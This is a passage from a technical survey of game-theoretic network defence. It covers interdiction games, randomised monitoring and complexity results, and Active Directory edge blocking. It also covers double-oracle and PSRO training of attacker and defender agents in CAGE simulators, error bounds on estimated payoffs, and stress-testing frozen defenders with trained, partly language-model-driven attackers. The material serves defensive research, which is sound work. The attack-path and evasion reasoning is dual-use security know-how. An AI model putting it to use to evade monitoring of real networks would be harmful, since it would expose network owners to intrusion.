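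These methods also handle inspections that sometimes fail. Give each link a capacity of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that an inspection there detects the attacker, and compute the maximum flow $F$, the most that these capacities allow to move from entry to target. The attacker's best strategy limits the probability of detection to $1/F$. In the three-route network, suppose the best sensor on one route always works and the best sensors on the other two work half the time. The capacities are 1, 2 and 2, so $F=5$ and the inspector catches the attacker one time in five. The inspector should use the reliable sensor with probability 1/5 and each unreliable one with probability 2/5. If it used the reliable sensor more often, the attacker would avoid that route.

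*Network Disconnection Games* (Baïou and Barahona, 2016) analyzes a zero-sum game in which a saboteur tampers with every link of some cut to disconnect two points, and the inspector again checks one link. The shortest path between the points determines the value of the game. If that path has $L$ links and inspections never fail, an inspector that checks one of them at random finds the saboteur with probability $1/L$, because every cut includes a link of that path. If each of the three routes has two links, the inspector catches an intruder with probability 1/3 and a saboteur with probability 1/2. A fourth route of the same length would lower the chance of catching the intruder but not the saboteur.

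### Removing several links

An attacker copying out a large database can use many routes at once, which makes the contest a game about volume. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, analyse a flow player who sends as much as possible through links of limited capacity and an interdictor who removes $k$ of the links. Let $x$ be the planned flow, $\mu$ the set of removed links and $f(\mu,x)$ the amount that still arrives, which here counts as the defender's loss. If the defender removes its links first and the attacker sees which ones have gone, the loss is

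$$Z_{\text{fixed}}=\min_{\mu}\,\max_{x}\, f(\mu,x).$$

If the attacker has to settle its plan first, the loss is $\max_x\min_\mu f(\mu,x)$, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

Bertsimas and colleagues show how large the gap can get using a network where many thin links lead into a relay and a few unlimited links lead out of it. In a version with 100 incoming links of capacity 1 and four unlimited outgoing links, the defender can remove three links. If the defender goes first, removing three outgoing links achieves nothing, since the fourth can carry everything. Its best option is to remove three incoming links, which lets 97 units through. If the attacker has to plan first, its best plan is to send 25 units over each outgoing link. The defender then removes three of those links, and 25 units get through.

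A defender can move first and still get the better result by randomising. It leaves one randomly chosen outgoing link open and tells the attacker the probabilities but not which link it chose. An average of 25 of the attacker's 100 units arrive, no matter how the attacker divides them.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that this works in every network. Write $\alpha$ for the defender's probability distribution over sets of links and $\beta$ for a distribution over flows. Then

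$$\min_\alpha\max_x f(\alpha,x)=\min_\alpha\max_\beta f(\alpha,\beta)=\max_\beta\min_\alpha f(\alpha,\beta)=\max_\beta\min_\mu f(\mu,\beta)=\max_x\min_\mu f(\mu,x).$$

The first equality holds because the attacker gains nothing by randomising. The average of several flows is also a permissible flow, and it delivers at least as much as the random mixture does on average. The next step uses Abraham Wald's version of the minimax theorem, which allows one side infinitely many plans. The defender can then best-respond to a known mixture without randomising, and the last step again replaces the attacker's mixture with its average. So a defender that moves first but hides the result of its random draw does as well as one that sees the attacker's plan before choosing.

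Randomising can divide the loss by at most $k+1$. In the example, it divides the loss by 97/25, or 3.88. This factor approaches 4 as the number of thin links grows, so no smaller bound would hold for every network. A defender that can remove only one link can at best halve its loss by randomising.

The proof of the bound uses a simpler problem in which no link may carry more than $\theta$. Let $V$ be the largest flow under that limit, with $\theta$ chosen to maximise $V-k\theta$. Removing $k$ links reduces the flow by at most $k\theta$, so the attacker can guarantee itself $V-k\theta$ even against a randomising defender. A defender with a fixed choice can hold the attacker to $V$, because at the best $\theta$ some bottleneck cut has fewer than $k$ links with capacity above the limit, and the defender can remove them all. If $V-k\theta$ is at least $V/(k+1)$, the bound follows. If it is smaller,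 some bottleneck cut has exactly $k$ links with capacity $\theta$ or more. Removing those links leaves $V-k\theta$, so the defender gains nothing by randomising.

### Traffic that can reroute and traffic that can't

The formulas above describe the arc-based version of the flow game, in which the attacker plans an amount of traffic for each link. If some links disappear, it can reroute traffic over the others, as long as none carries more than planned. This resembles an attacker whose tools fall back on other connections. In the path-based version, the attacker assigns traffic to complete paths and loses everything on a path with a missing link, like an attacker that has set up a fixed chain of tunnels.

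Another network from Bertsimas and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how the arc-based and path-based games differ. Sixty links of capacity 1 and one link of capacity 90 lead into a relay, three unlimited links lead out, and the defender can remove two links. The attacker's best plan sends 50 units over each outgoing link. In the arc-based game, the defender's best reply is to remove two outgoing links, and 50 units arrive. In the path-based game, the defender does better by removing the link of capacity 90 and one outgoing link. The 60 units on the links of capacity 1 would still reach the relay, but a third of them belong to paths through the removed outgoing link, so only 40 arrive.

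With randomisation, the arc-based loss can be up to $k$ times the path-based loss, and the two are equal when the defender removes only one link. How a flow is divided into paths can also matter, even when the amount on every link stays the same. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) gives a network in which one division of a flow guarantees that 1 unit survives the worst removal, while another division of the same flow guarantees nothing. A tester who records only the amount of traffic on each link would therefore miss part of the attacker's strategy.

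### Which versions a computer can solve

Whether an exact solution is practical on a large network depends on how many links the defender can remove and what happens to the traffic.

| Defender's choice | One link | A fixed number above one | Any number, given as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of links | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Random, arc-based flow | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
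| Random, path-based flow | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A defender choosing a fixed set of two links can try every pair and compute the maximum flow that remains after removing each one. Randomising makes the path-based problem harder, although allowing mixtures makes the search easier in many optimisation problems.

The path-based entry for two or more links was uncertain for years. Du and Chandrasekaran published a proof of hardness in 2007, and Bertsimas and colleagues relied on it. Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, found a flaw in the proof. It showed that optimising an arbitrary linear objective over the relevant set of solutions is hard, but the interdiction game only uses objectives of a special form. In the networks that the proof constructed, removing two links was enough to cut off the target, so the answer was always zero and required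 no computation. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, gave a valid proof that starts from a graph-colouring problem instead.

Several special cases remain easy. Disser and Matuschke show that when all capacities are equal, any maximum flow is also the attacker's safest plan, and the amount that survives is the size of the smallest cut minus $k$. The capped-flow problem from the previous proof also gives an approximation, which is within a factor of 4/3 of the true path-based value when two links are removed.

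Replacing the limit on links with a price for each one helps too. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, let the interdictor inspect as many links as it likes at a cost, charge the other side for transport, and find equilibria in polynomial time. (Such costs stop the payoffs from being exact opposites, but some games of this kind convert into zero-sum ones.)

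The applications closest to computer security concern Active Directory, which manages accounts and permissions on Windows networks. In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) model the network as a graph whose nodes are computers, accounts and security groups. A link means that control of one node gives access to the next. The attacker starts from one of several entry points and takes the path most likely to reach the domain administrator's account, and the defender can block a limited number of links by revoking access. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) studies a related model and proves that both sides' problems are #P-hard, which makes them at least as hard as any problem in NP. Its heuristic still came within 1% of the best defence on the R500 test graph.

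These defenders choose one set of links to block, and the attacker sees it. This is a reasonable model of revoking access, because an administrator has to audit logs to check that nobody needs the access, and can't change permissions every day. Monitoring is easier to randomise. A blue agent can therefore benefit from hiding its random choice for some actions, such as monitoring, but not for others, such as revoking access.

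### What the theory predicts for simulated networks

If interdiction theory describes simulated intrusions, a good blue agent should concentrate its monitoring on a small cut. CAGE Challenge 2 has obvious candidates because, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), only certain hosts in each subnet can connect to other subnets, so an intruder has to pass through them. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) derives the same advice for Cut-The-Rope, a game about attack paths leading to a valuable asset. The defender does best to guard the smallest set of nodes that separates the attacker from the asset or, on a single path, the point nearest the asset.

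The prediction weakens when each action reduces the payoff of the player who takes it. Dahan and colleagues show that the interdictor may then inspect several links on the same path, and the links that matter don't form a single cut. Since CAGE Challenge 2 deducts points for each restoration, a blue agent that spreads its effort beyond one cut isn't necessarily playing badly.

A fixed defence should also lose to an attacker that reroutes, unless the defence covers a whole cut. In the three-route network, a blue agent that always watches the same route catches a shortest-path script every time if the script uses that route. A red agent trained against the same defender should learn to use another route, and the capture rate should fall from 1 to 0. If the blue agent instead chose a route uniformly at random each time, the capture rate would be 1/3 against both attackers.

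Finally, the value of the game should depend on the network's shape, and not necessarily on its number of machines. Adding a fourth separate route to the database lowers the probability of catching the attacker from 1/3 to 1/4, while adding fifty machines behind an existing bottleneck leaves it unchanged. The same blue agent could therefore score very differently on two networks of 13 hosts, and adding a backup link may weaken the defense more than adding a subnet.

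No published simulator study appears to test any of these predictions directly. Some studies vary the network but not the attacker's response. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) uses many topologies, but its red agent picks nodes at random under a fixed configuration. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) generates random networks of three or four subnets in CybORG. Three learned defenders suffered averages of 2, 29 and 99 harmful impacts, compared with 837 and 964 for two rule-based ones. They all faced the script that takes the shortest path to the critical services, so the results don't measure how they would do against an attacker that looked for another route.

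*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a more realistic trial, has the same gap. It ran 134 episodes after removing hosts at random. All the defenders were deterministic, and the attacker had two preset configurations.

*Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) models an evader that doesn't respond to the interdictor's choice, and recommends this model when the evader is a process on the network rather than a rational agent. A scripted red agent that ignores the defence fits that description, and the best defence against it may be far from the minimax defence.

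Research on Active Directory comes closer to testing rerouting. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), the attacker sees which links the defender has blocked and plans around them. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (2023) trains an attacker against many blocking plans at once. Neither paper compares a fixed defence with a randomised one. A direct test would train a red agent against each kind of defence, on networks with the same number of hosts and minimum cuts of one, two and three links. If the defender could inspect one link per run and always caught an attacker crossing it, the minimax capture rates would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

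### Time, partial views and second attempts

The basic interdiction game gives each side one move, whereas an intrusion takes many steps and the intruder keeps the access it has gained. The Active Directory models represent part of this process. An attempt to cross a link can succeed, fail or trigger detection. Detection ends the attack, but after a failure the attacker can try other links from any node it already controls. In *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some links also switch on and off over time, so a cut that protects the network at one time may not protect it later.

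Long plans can also be represented as paths through a layered graph. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for pursuit and evasion, among other games. Computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time if payoffs are linear, but with binary payoffs even finding a best response can be intractable.

In Washburn and Wood's game, the inspector and the evader both know the network, although the paper extends the game to unknown origins and destinations. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) studies repeated interdiction in which the defender starts with incomplete knowledge of the network and the evader knows all of it. In CybORG, neither side sees the whole network, and the blue agent may not know that an intrusion has begun. Watching the smallest cut helps the blue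 agent little if it can't tell an intruder's traffic there from a user's.

Capture is also less final in a simulator such as CAGE Challenge 2, where the attacker keeps its first foothold and can come back after a restoration. Suppose the attacker in the three-route network may start again after each capture, and the inspector draws a new route each time. The attacker then gets through within three attempts with probability 26/27. A 1/3 chance of capture is still the best the inspector can guarantee on each attempt, but it only delays the attacker. The owner's loss then depends on how long the attacker holds the database and how many restorations are needed to remove the attacker, and neither quantity appears in a game that ends at the first capture.

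## Training both sides towards equilibrium in a simulator

A partially observable stochastic game can represent an intrusion that unfolds over many steps while neither side sees the whole network. CybORG and similar simulators run such games. The games' payoff tables are too large to write down, so researchers train a few strategies for each side, solve the smaller game those strategies form, and use the solution to decide what to train next.

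### A game in many steps

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) defines such a game for network defence. The state of the network records how every machine is configured, what weaknesses it has and whether the attacker controls it. At each step, each side picks an action. The state and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, which is why the game is called stochastic. The defender's reward is the attacker's reward with its sign reversed.

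Each player sees only an observation that depends on the state, such as an alert that may be false. A discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Lanier and Vorobeychik use 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

A strategy here is again a whole trained policy. Each entry in the payoff table is the average score from many simulated games between two policies. Training one side against a frozen opposing policy is a search for a best response.

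### Learners that chase each other

The simplest way to train both sides is to alternate. The developer trains an attacker against the current defender, then a defender against that attacker, and so on, each time using only the opponent's latest version.

Training each side against the other's latest version can go in circles, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If the first player always plays rock, training against it produces an opponent that always plays paper. The next round of training produces scissors, and the one after that produces rock again. Training never reaches the equilibrium, which is to play each option a third of the time, and every version loses every game to some opponent. A log of the results still looks like steady progress, because each new version always beats the one before it.

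Training on the two-machine network, where the database is worth 3 and the web server is worth 1, would cycle in the same way. If a developer stops training while the defender is monitoring the web server, the deployed defender will have a worst-case loss of 3, four times the value of the game.

### Keeping the old opponents

Double oracle avoids these cycles by keeping every earlier strategy. Each side has a list of strategies, which can start with just one. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe three steps in each round:

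1. Solve the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies on its list. This gives an equilibrium mixture for each side.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all possible strategies and not just those on the list.
3. Add the new best responses to the lists and start again.

The procedure stops when neither best response improves on the current mixtures. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the same procedure, with reinforcement learning as the search method in step 2.

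The two-machine game is small enough to run by hand. Suppose the defender's list starts with monitoring the database and the attacker's starts with attacking it.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Loss in restricted game | Best attack on defender's mixture | Best defence against attacker's mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | database | database | 0 | web server, loss 1 | database, loss 0 | 1 |
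| 2 | database | database, web server | 1 | web server, loss 1 | web server, loss 0 | 1 |
| 3 | database, web server | database, web server | 3/4 | either, loss 3/4 | either, loss 3/4 | 0 |

In round 1, the attacker finds that the web server is open and adds an attack on it. In round 2, the attacker always uses the new attack, so the defender adds the option of monitoring the web server. In round 3, the restricted game is the same as the full game, so its solution is the equilibrium found earlier.

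The gap in the last column is the difference between the two best-response losses, and the search is over when the gap is zero.

If we add the printer worth 1/2, which neither side uses at equilibrium, the algorithm goes through the same three rounds and stops without putting the printer on either list. Double oracle is appealing for large games because it needs a payoff table only for the strategies that turn out to be useful, although the search in step 2 still has to consider the rest.

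McMahan, Gordon and Blum proved in 2003 that double oracle reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact. A strategy already on the list can't improve on the restricted equilibrium, so each round either adds a new strategy or ends the search. The search must end because a finite game has finitely many strategies. At that point, neither player has a strategy in the full game that does better against the opponent's mixture, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The theorem gives no estimate of the number of rounds, and in the worst case the lists grow to include every strategy.

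### Best responses from a learner

In a network simulator nobody can compute an exact best response, so a trained policy has to be used as an approximation. If every trained response is within $\delta$ of the best possible and the loop stops when neither side's trained response gains more than $\varepsilon$, then neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon+\delta$ by changing strategy. But $\delta$ is rarely known when the policies are trained by reinforcement learning.

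Suppose the attacker's learner in the two-machine game never learns to exploit the web server. In round 1 it returns the attack on the database, the gap is zero and the loop stops. The developer then has a defender that always monitors the database and has a measured exploitability of zero. But an intruder who can exploit the web server takes 1 from the owner every time.

Missing a good defence is less dangerous than missing a good attack. The owner ends up with a weaker defender than was possible, but the estimate of what attackers can do to that defender is still right. A missed attack makes that estimate too low, so measured exploitability is, apart from sampling noise, a lower limit on the true figure.

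In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) explain that, with approximate responses, the algorithm converges on a "resource bounded" equilibrium. In this equilibrium, neither side gains more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any strategy its learner can find with the computing power available. The worst-case attacker in this guarantee is therefore the worst one that the developer could train with that computing power.

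### What a growing pool gained in the CAGE Challenges

Palmer and colleagues ran this kind of training in CAGE Challenges 2 and 4. They first had to modify the simulators, which did not support training a defender and an attacker against each other.

Their first change to double oracle, *multiple response oracles*, runs several learning methods in each round and adds all the resulting policies to the list. Several teams have published defenders for these contests that process observations and store information differently, and nobody knows in advance which method will produce the best reply to a given mixture of attackers. The convergence argument still holds, because the best of several responses is at least as good as any one of them.

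The second change speeds up training. In these games the large penalties come late, when the attacker reaches an operational server, while the moves that led there happened much earlier in the user subnets. Developers often add bonus rewards for intermediate progress, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. In one classic case that Palmer and colleagues cite, simulated footballers rewarded for completing passes lost interest in scoring. To avoid this, they use a bonus of the form

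$$F(s,s')=\tau\,(\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a number attached to each state and $\tau$ is a scale factor. Discount the bonuses and add them up over a long run, and each $\Phi$ term cancels with the next one except for the first:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\tau\,\Phi(s_0).$$

This total depends only on where the run starts, so it is the same for every policy. The best policy with the bonus is therefore also the best without it. Palmer and colleagues compute $\Phi$ from estimates of how good each state is, learned by earlier policies in the pool. They normalise these estimates and weight each policy's by its probability in the current mixture.

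Attackers trained against the resulting defenders struggled to find new tactics that worked. The shaped rewards could also produce significantly stronger defenders than the plain method did.

Their third measure, starting each new policy from an earlier one instead of from random weights, made the rounds shorter. In CAGE Challenge 2, however, the process did not converge until they added full-length rounds with attackers trained from random weights. This is probably because an attacker that starts from an old policy mainly explores similar attacks. A tester who relies only on such attackers could stop testing too early.

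*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) gives earlier figures for multiple response oracles, which the defence company BAE Systems developed. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender's exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. The poster treats zero or below as the desired outcome, since it means the attacker found no better response.

True exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current strategy. A figure of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the mixture of attacks it was meant to improve on. The defender may well be strong, but since training failed to match attacks already in the pool, the result is weak evidence of what a better attacker could do. In PrimAITE, another simulator, a genetic algorithm searched for attacks, and exploitability fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036. That figure is still positive, so the search found an attack slightly better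 than the existing ones.

### Networks with thousands of devices

On a large network, each best response takes a lot of computation because the learner has to consider every action on every device at every step. Lanier and Vorobeychik's method, MetaDOAR, adds a filter that picks a few devices for the learner to consider. It builds on DOAR, a version of double oracle that trains one neural network to propose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how good they are.

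The filter describes each device by a random identifying tag, its number of connections, and whether the player can see it and the attacker owns it. It turns this description into a vector $z_i$, turns the player's current observation $o$ into another vector $h(o)$, and gives device $i$ the score

$$\text{score}(i\mid o)=z_i^{\top}h(o)+b.$$

MetaDOAR passes only the $k$ highest-scoring visible devices to DOAR. Training raises the selected devices' scores when the reward is high and lowers them when it is low. The number $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of devices, so in the main experiments it is 3 for 1,000 devices and 4 for 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's recent estimates and reuses them where the network has hardly changed.

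A filter can throw away the best action. Suppose that doing so never costs more than $\Delta$ at a single step. The total cost is then at most

$$\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\cdots=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $100\,\Delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$. This is a bound of the kind that double oracle needs, but it covers only the filter. Lanier and Vorobeychik derive it by assuming that the learner knows the exact value of every action, and they give no bound for the errors that come from reusing old estimates.

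The method was tested in CyGym, a network security simulator, against DOAR and five other learning methods. The scores are average payoffs per device after double oracle finished.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 24.88 | 50.01 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 0.008 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

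MetaDOAR has the highest average at every size, though each figure comes from only two training runs and the error margins at ten devices are about half the score. The experiments also included networks of 20,000 devices, but only to compare speed and memory. At that size, the standard multi-agent methods ran out of memory and MetaDOAR did not.

The payoffs are harder to interpret as evidence about security. Lanier and Vorobeychik average the attacker's payoff with the defender's. The paper defines the contest as zero-sum, so that average should always be zero. The positive scores imply that the payoffs in the experiment were not exactly opposed, and a high average doesn't show that the defender is hard to exploit. The experiment supports the claim that double oracle can run on networks of this size, but it doesn't establish whether the defenders it produces there are close to minimax.

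### Payoffs that are only estimates

Even when the best responses are good, double oracle solves a table of estimated payoffs. Each entry is an average over simulated runs, and halving its random error takes about four times as many runs. The table also grows quickly, since 14 strategies on each side make 196 entries. A tester therefore needs to know how much an error in an entry can distort the solution.

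If no estimated loss differs from the true loss by more than $t$, then an equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2t$-equilibrium of the true game, meaning neither side can gain more than $2t$ by switching strategies. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, credit this result to Karl Tuyls and co-authors.

The proof takes one line for each side. A mixture only averages entries, so the expected loss from any pair of mixtures is also wrong by at most $t$. Let $(\hat x,\hat y)$ be an equilibrium of the estimated game. For any other defence $x$,

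$$L(x,\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat L(x,\hat y)-t\;\ge\;\hat L(\hat x,\hat y)-t\;\ge\;L(\hat x,\hat y)-2t.$$

The first and last steps use the error limit. The middle step holds because $\hat x$ is a best response to $\hat y$ in the estimated game. So switching to $x$ saves the defender at most $2t$. The attacker's case is the same with the inequalities reversed. The factor of two appears because the estimates may make the chosen strategy look better than it is and the alternative look worse. The argument does not require the payoffs to be opposed.

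If the game is zero-sum, the defender's worst loss also exceeds the game's true value by at most $2t$. This is because the value of the estimated game is within $t$ of the true value, and the worst loss is within $t$ of what the estimates predict.

Suppose a simulator sets the loss from an unmonitored database at 2.5 instead of 3, and the loss from an unmonitored web server at 1.5 instead of 1, so $t=0.5$. In the solution of the estimated game, the defender monitors the database with probability 5/8 and the attacker targets it with probability 3/8. If both sides use these strategies in the true game, the owner loses 0.81 on average. The attacker could raise that loss by 0.31, to 1.125, by always targeting the database, and the defender could reduce it by 0.19 by always monitoring the database. Both changes are well under the limit of $2t=1$.

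The bound is loose because it charges every error at the full rate, including errors in entries that hardly matter. Lanier and colleagues weight the errors by the opponent's strategy instead. For each pure defence $i$, let

$$e_i=\sum_j \hat y_j\,\bigl|\hat L_{ij}-L_{ij}\bigr|,$$

which is the average error in that row, weighted by how often the attacker plays each column. Repeating the proof with $e_i$ in place of $t$ shows that the defender can save at most

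$$\max_i e_i+\sum_i \hat x_i e_i\;\le\;2\max_i e_i\;\le\;2t.$$

In the example, the two rows have weighted errors of 0.31 and 0.19, so the middle bound is 0.625 instead of 1. Accounting for the direction of each error tightens the bound further, because only errors that undervalue an alternative or overvalue the current choice can mislead a player. This version gives exactly 0.31 for the attacker and 0.19 for the defender.

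An error in a column that the attacker never plays has no effect on the defender's possible saving. It can still affect the attacker's possible gain, if the defender plays the row it sits in. An entry is harmless to both only if neither side's mixture uses it. If the mixtures use $s_D$ of the defender's $n_D$ strategies and $s_A$ of the attacker's $n_A$, the number of entries that matter is

$$n_D s_A+n_A s_D-s_D s_A.$$

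With the printer added, the network gives a table of nine entries, and each side uses two of its three strategies. Every entry matters except the one where the defender monitors the printer and the attacker hits it.

### Spending simulations where they matter

More entries can be skipped in larger tables. If each side has 21 strategies and uses only two, just 80 of the 441 entries matter. But identifying those 80 requires solving the game, which in turn requires the entries. *Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling*, the method Lanier and colleagues propose, handles this by repeatedly guessing the equilibrium as it runs.

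The method first trains a group of small neural networks on every entry simulated so far to predict the missing payoffs. It fills the gaps in the table with their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It then solves many versions of the table, with the uncertain entries drawn at random around their predictions, to estimate how often each side will play each strategy. It scores each unsimulated entry by multiplying its uncertainty by the estimated probabilities that the two players choose the corresponding strategies. The method simulates the entry with the highest score and repeats the process, retraining the networks from time to time, until it has used up its budget.

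The method occasionally picks an entry at random instead, because the prediction model can fail to distinguish two policies with very different payoffs. Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule relying only on the model and past results can miss the entry that matters.

The main experiments use synthetic games because researchers can compute the true exploitability in them. In one, each strategy has a hidden quality, and the payoffs depend on the product of the two players' qualities. In the other, Colonel Blotto, the players divide soldiers among battlefields that they value differently. Neither game is zero-sum. PSRO ran for twelve rounds as each player's list grew from 3 to 14 strategies, and each method could simulate 5% of the payoff table per round. Exploitability is reported as a fraction of the payoff range, averaged over sixteen runs.

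| Method | Simulated episodes | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method initially did worse than its rivals in the hidden-quality game, with an exploitability of 0.262 in the first round against 0.180 for minimum-regret-first search, an older heuristic. It improved relative to them as its prediction model accumulated data. About 62% of its advantage over random choice came from predicting the missing entries and 38% from choosing which ones to simulate.

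In the hidden-quality game, simulating only some of the payoff entries did slightly better than simulating all of them, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, full simulation was clearly better. The theory predicts this difference, because each side's equilibrium mixture in Blotto uses 12 of its 21 strategies. The entries that matter are those involving at least one of these strategies, which make up 360 of the 441, so only 81 can be skipped.

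The weighted bounds also held. Over 240 runs on fixed lists of strategies, the standard $2t$ bound typically overestimated the true exploitability by a factor of 11.4, and the tightest new bound by a factor of 2.3. All of these bounds require the true table. Lanier and colleagues derive another bound for testers who don't have it, which assumes that every unsimulated alternative has the highest possible payoff. This bound requires simulating every pairing of strategies that the two mixtures use, and it allows for random error in the simulated entries.

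The method also did best at the smallest budgets in two security simulators, CyGym and a game whose hosts are language-model agents. These tests were smaller, with six and seven strategies per side and all but 11 and 13 of the table entries already filled in. Exploitability counted only switches to strategies in the table, so neither it nor the new bounds cover an attack that nobody has trained. Sampling payoffs more efficiently leaves more computing time for training attackers, but they still have to be trained.

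### Solving a small game at every step

The methods above treat a whole policy as one move in a payoff table. In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) instead solve a small game at each step of play. They train one critic that takes both players' observations and estimates the long-run payoff of every pair of actions. These estimates form a payoff matrix for the current step, and an equilibrium of that matrix gives each side a target mixture of actions. Each policy learns to match its target, while the critic learns from the payoffs that follow when the current policies play each other.

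Each agent thus trains towards an equilibrium of the estimated step game rather than a best response to the other's latest version, which should reduce the cycling. The method also doesn't need a stored pool or a growing table.

During training, the critic receives both players' observations, but the defender acts only on its own. If several situations look the same to the defender, its policy learns the average of the target mixed strategies for those situations, which may not be a good strategy.

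In this example, only the attacker can tell two equally likely situations apart. In one, the machines are worth 3 and 1 as before, and the defender's target is to monitor the first with probability 3/4. In the other, both are worth 1 and the target is 1/2. If the defender uses the average, 5/8, in both situations, an attacker who knows the situation can inflict an expected loss of 0.875. Using 3/4 in both would limit the expected loss to 0.75. Partial observation is normal in CybORG, so the method has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium there.

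Xie and colleagues trained both agents for 1,000 epochs in CAGE Challenge 2. They then tested the defender against B-line, a fixed attacker with an aggressive exploitation strategy, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The average reward settled at about −5,663 per episode, with a standard deviation of 4,350. The attacker disrupted operations 107 times in an average episode and 539 times in the worst. (The paper's discussion credits these disruptions to the defender as successful attacks, but its formula counts the attacker's.)

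The average reward rose over the 1,000 training epochs, so the defender learned something. But a score against one scripted attacker can't show whether the pair had reached an equilibrium. To test that, Xie and colleagues would have to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

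## Testing a defender: fixed attackers against trained ones

Most published scores for AI defenders come from tests against a scripted attacker. Apart from sampling noise, such a score can only understate the defender's worst-case loss. Let $x$ be the frozen defender, $y_0$ the script, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ any other attackers that the tester tries. Then

$$\begin{aligned}L(x,y_0)&\le\max_{0\le i\le n}L(x,y_i)\\&\le\max_y L(x,y).\end{aligned}$$

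The first line holds because the script is one of the attackers on the tester's list, and the second because the model allows every attacker on that list. The largest loss found is a lower limit on the worst case wherever the attackers come from, whether the tester writes them by hand, trains them or borrows them from an old contest.

Ranking defenders by a lower limit can put a more exploitable one first, as it did on the two-machine network. Only experiments can show how far the score lies below the worst case.

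### How CAGE Challenge 4 scores a defender

Much of the evidence comes from CAGE Challenge 4, in which five blue agents defend a simulated military network for 500 time steps. The layout, described in *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), has two deployed networks, a headquarters network, and an undefended contractor's network where the attacker starts. Each subnet gets 3 to 10 workstations and 1 to 6 servers at random, so a defender can't memorise the machines. TTCP splits the episode into three phases. All missions have the same low priority in the first phase. Missions in one deployed network have high priority in the second, and missions in the other have it in the third.

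The team loses points when simulated users can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes an action that disrupts operations. Its score is the average total per episode, and a perfect defence would score zero. Rice and colleagues audited the contest in November 2026 and report that an inactive defender scores about −6,593. The winning entry scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46.

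All the leaderboard scores come from testing defenders against a single attacker that ships with the simulator. It tracks how much access it has to each machine it has found and draws its next action from a table of probabilities for that level of access. Its runs vary a lot, but the probabilities stay the same whatever the defender does.

Researchers mostly compare new work with two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, because their developers released both the code and the trained policies. KEEP represents the network as a graph. It came fifth of 14 in the contest, and none of the four teams that beat it released a defender that others can run. H-MARL Expert, which appeared after the contest, uses a hand-written rule to switch each agent between investigating machines and recovering them.

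### Attackers trained against four defenders

Masukawa and colleagues froze four CAGE 4 defenders and trained a separate attacker against each one. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads a summary of an earlier attack and writes a plan. A second language model turns the plan into a program that replaces some of the stock attacker's decision rules. The simulator runs the program for a whole episode, and reinforcement learning adjusts the planner according to how far the attack got. Each planner trained for 2,400 episodes. Each training run is a single search for a best response, the step that double oracle repeats.

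The four defenders were a retrained copy of KEEP, two versions of H-MARL (H-MARL Expert and HMARL4), and MARL, in which each agent learned only from its own observations. The table shows average scores over three runs of 500 episodes.

| Defender | Stock attacker | GPT-4o as planner | Step-by-step attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Change from stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (retrained) | −202 | −351 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
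| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −192 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
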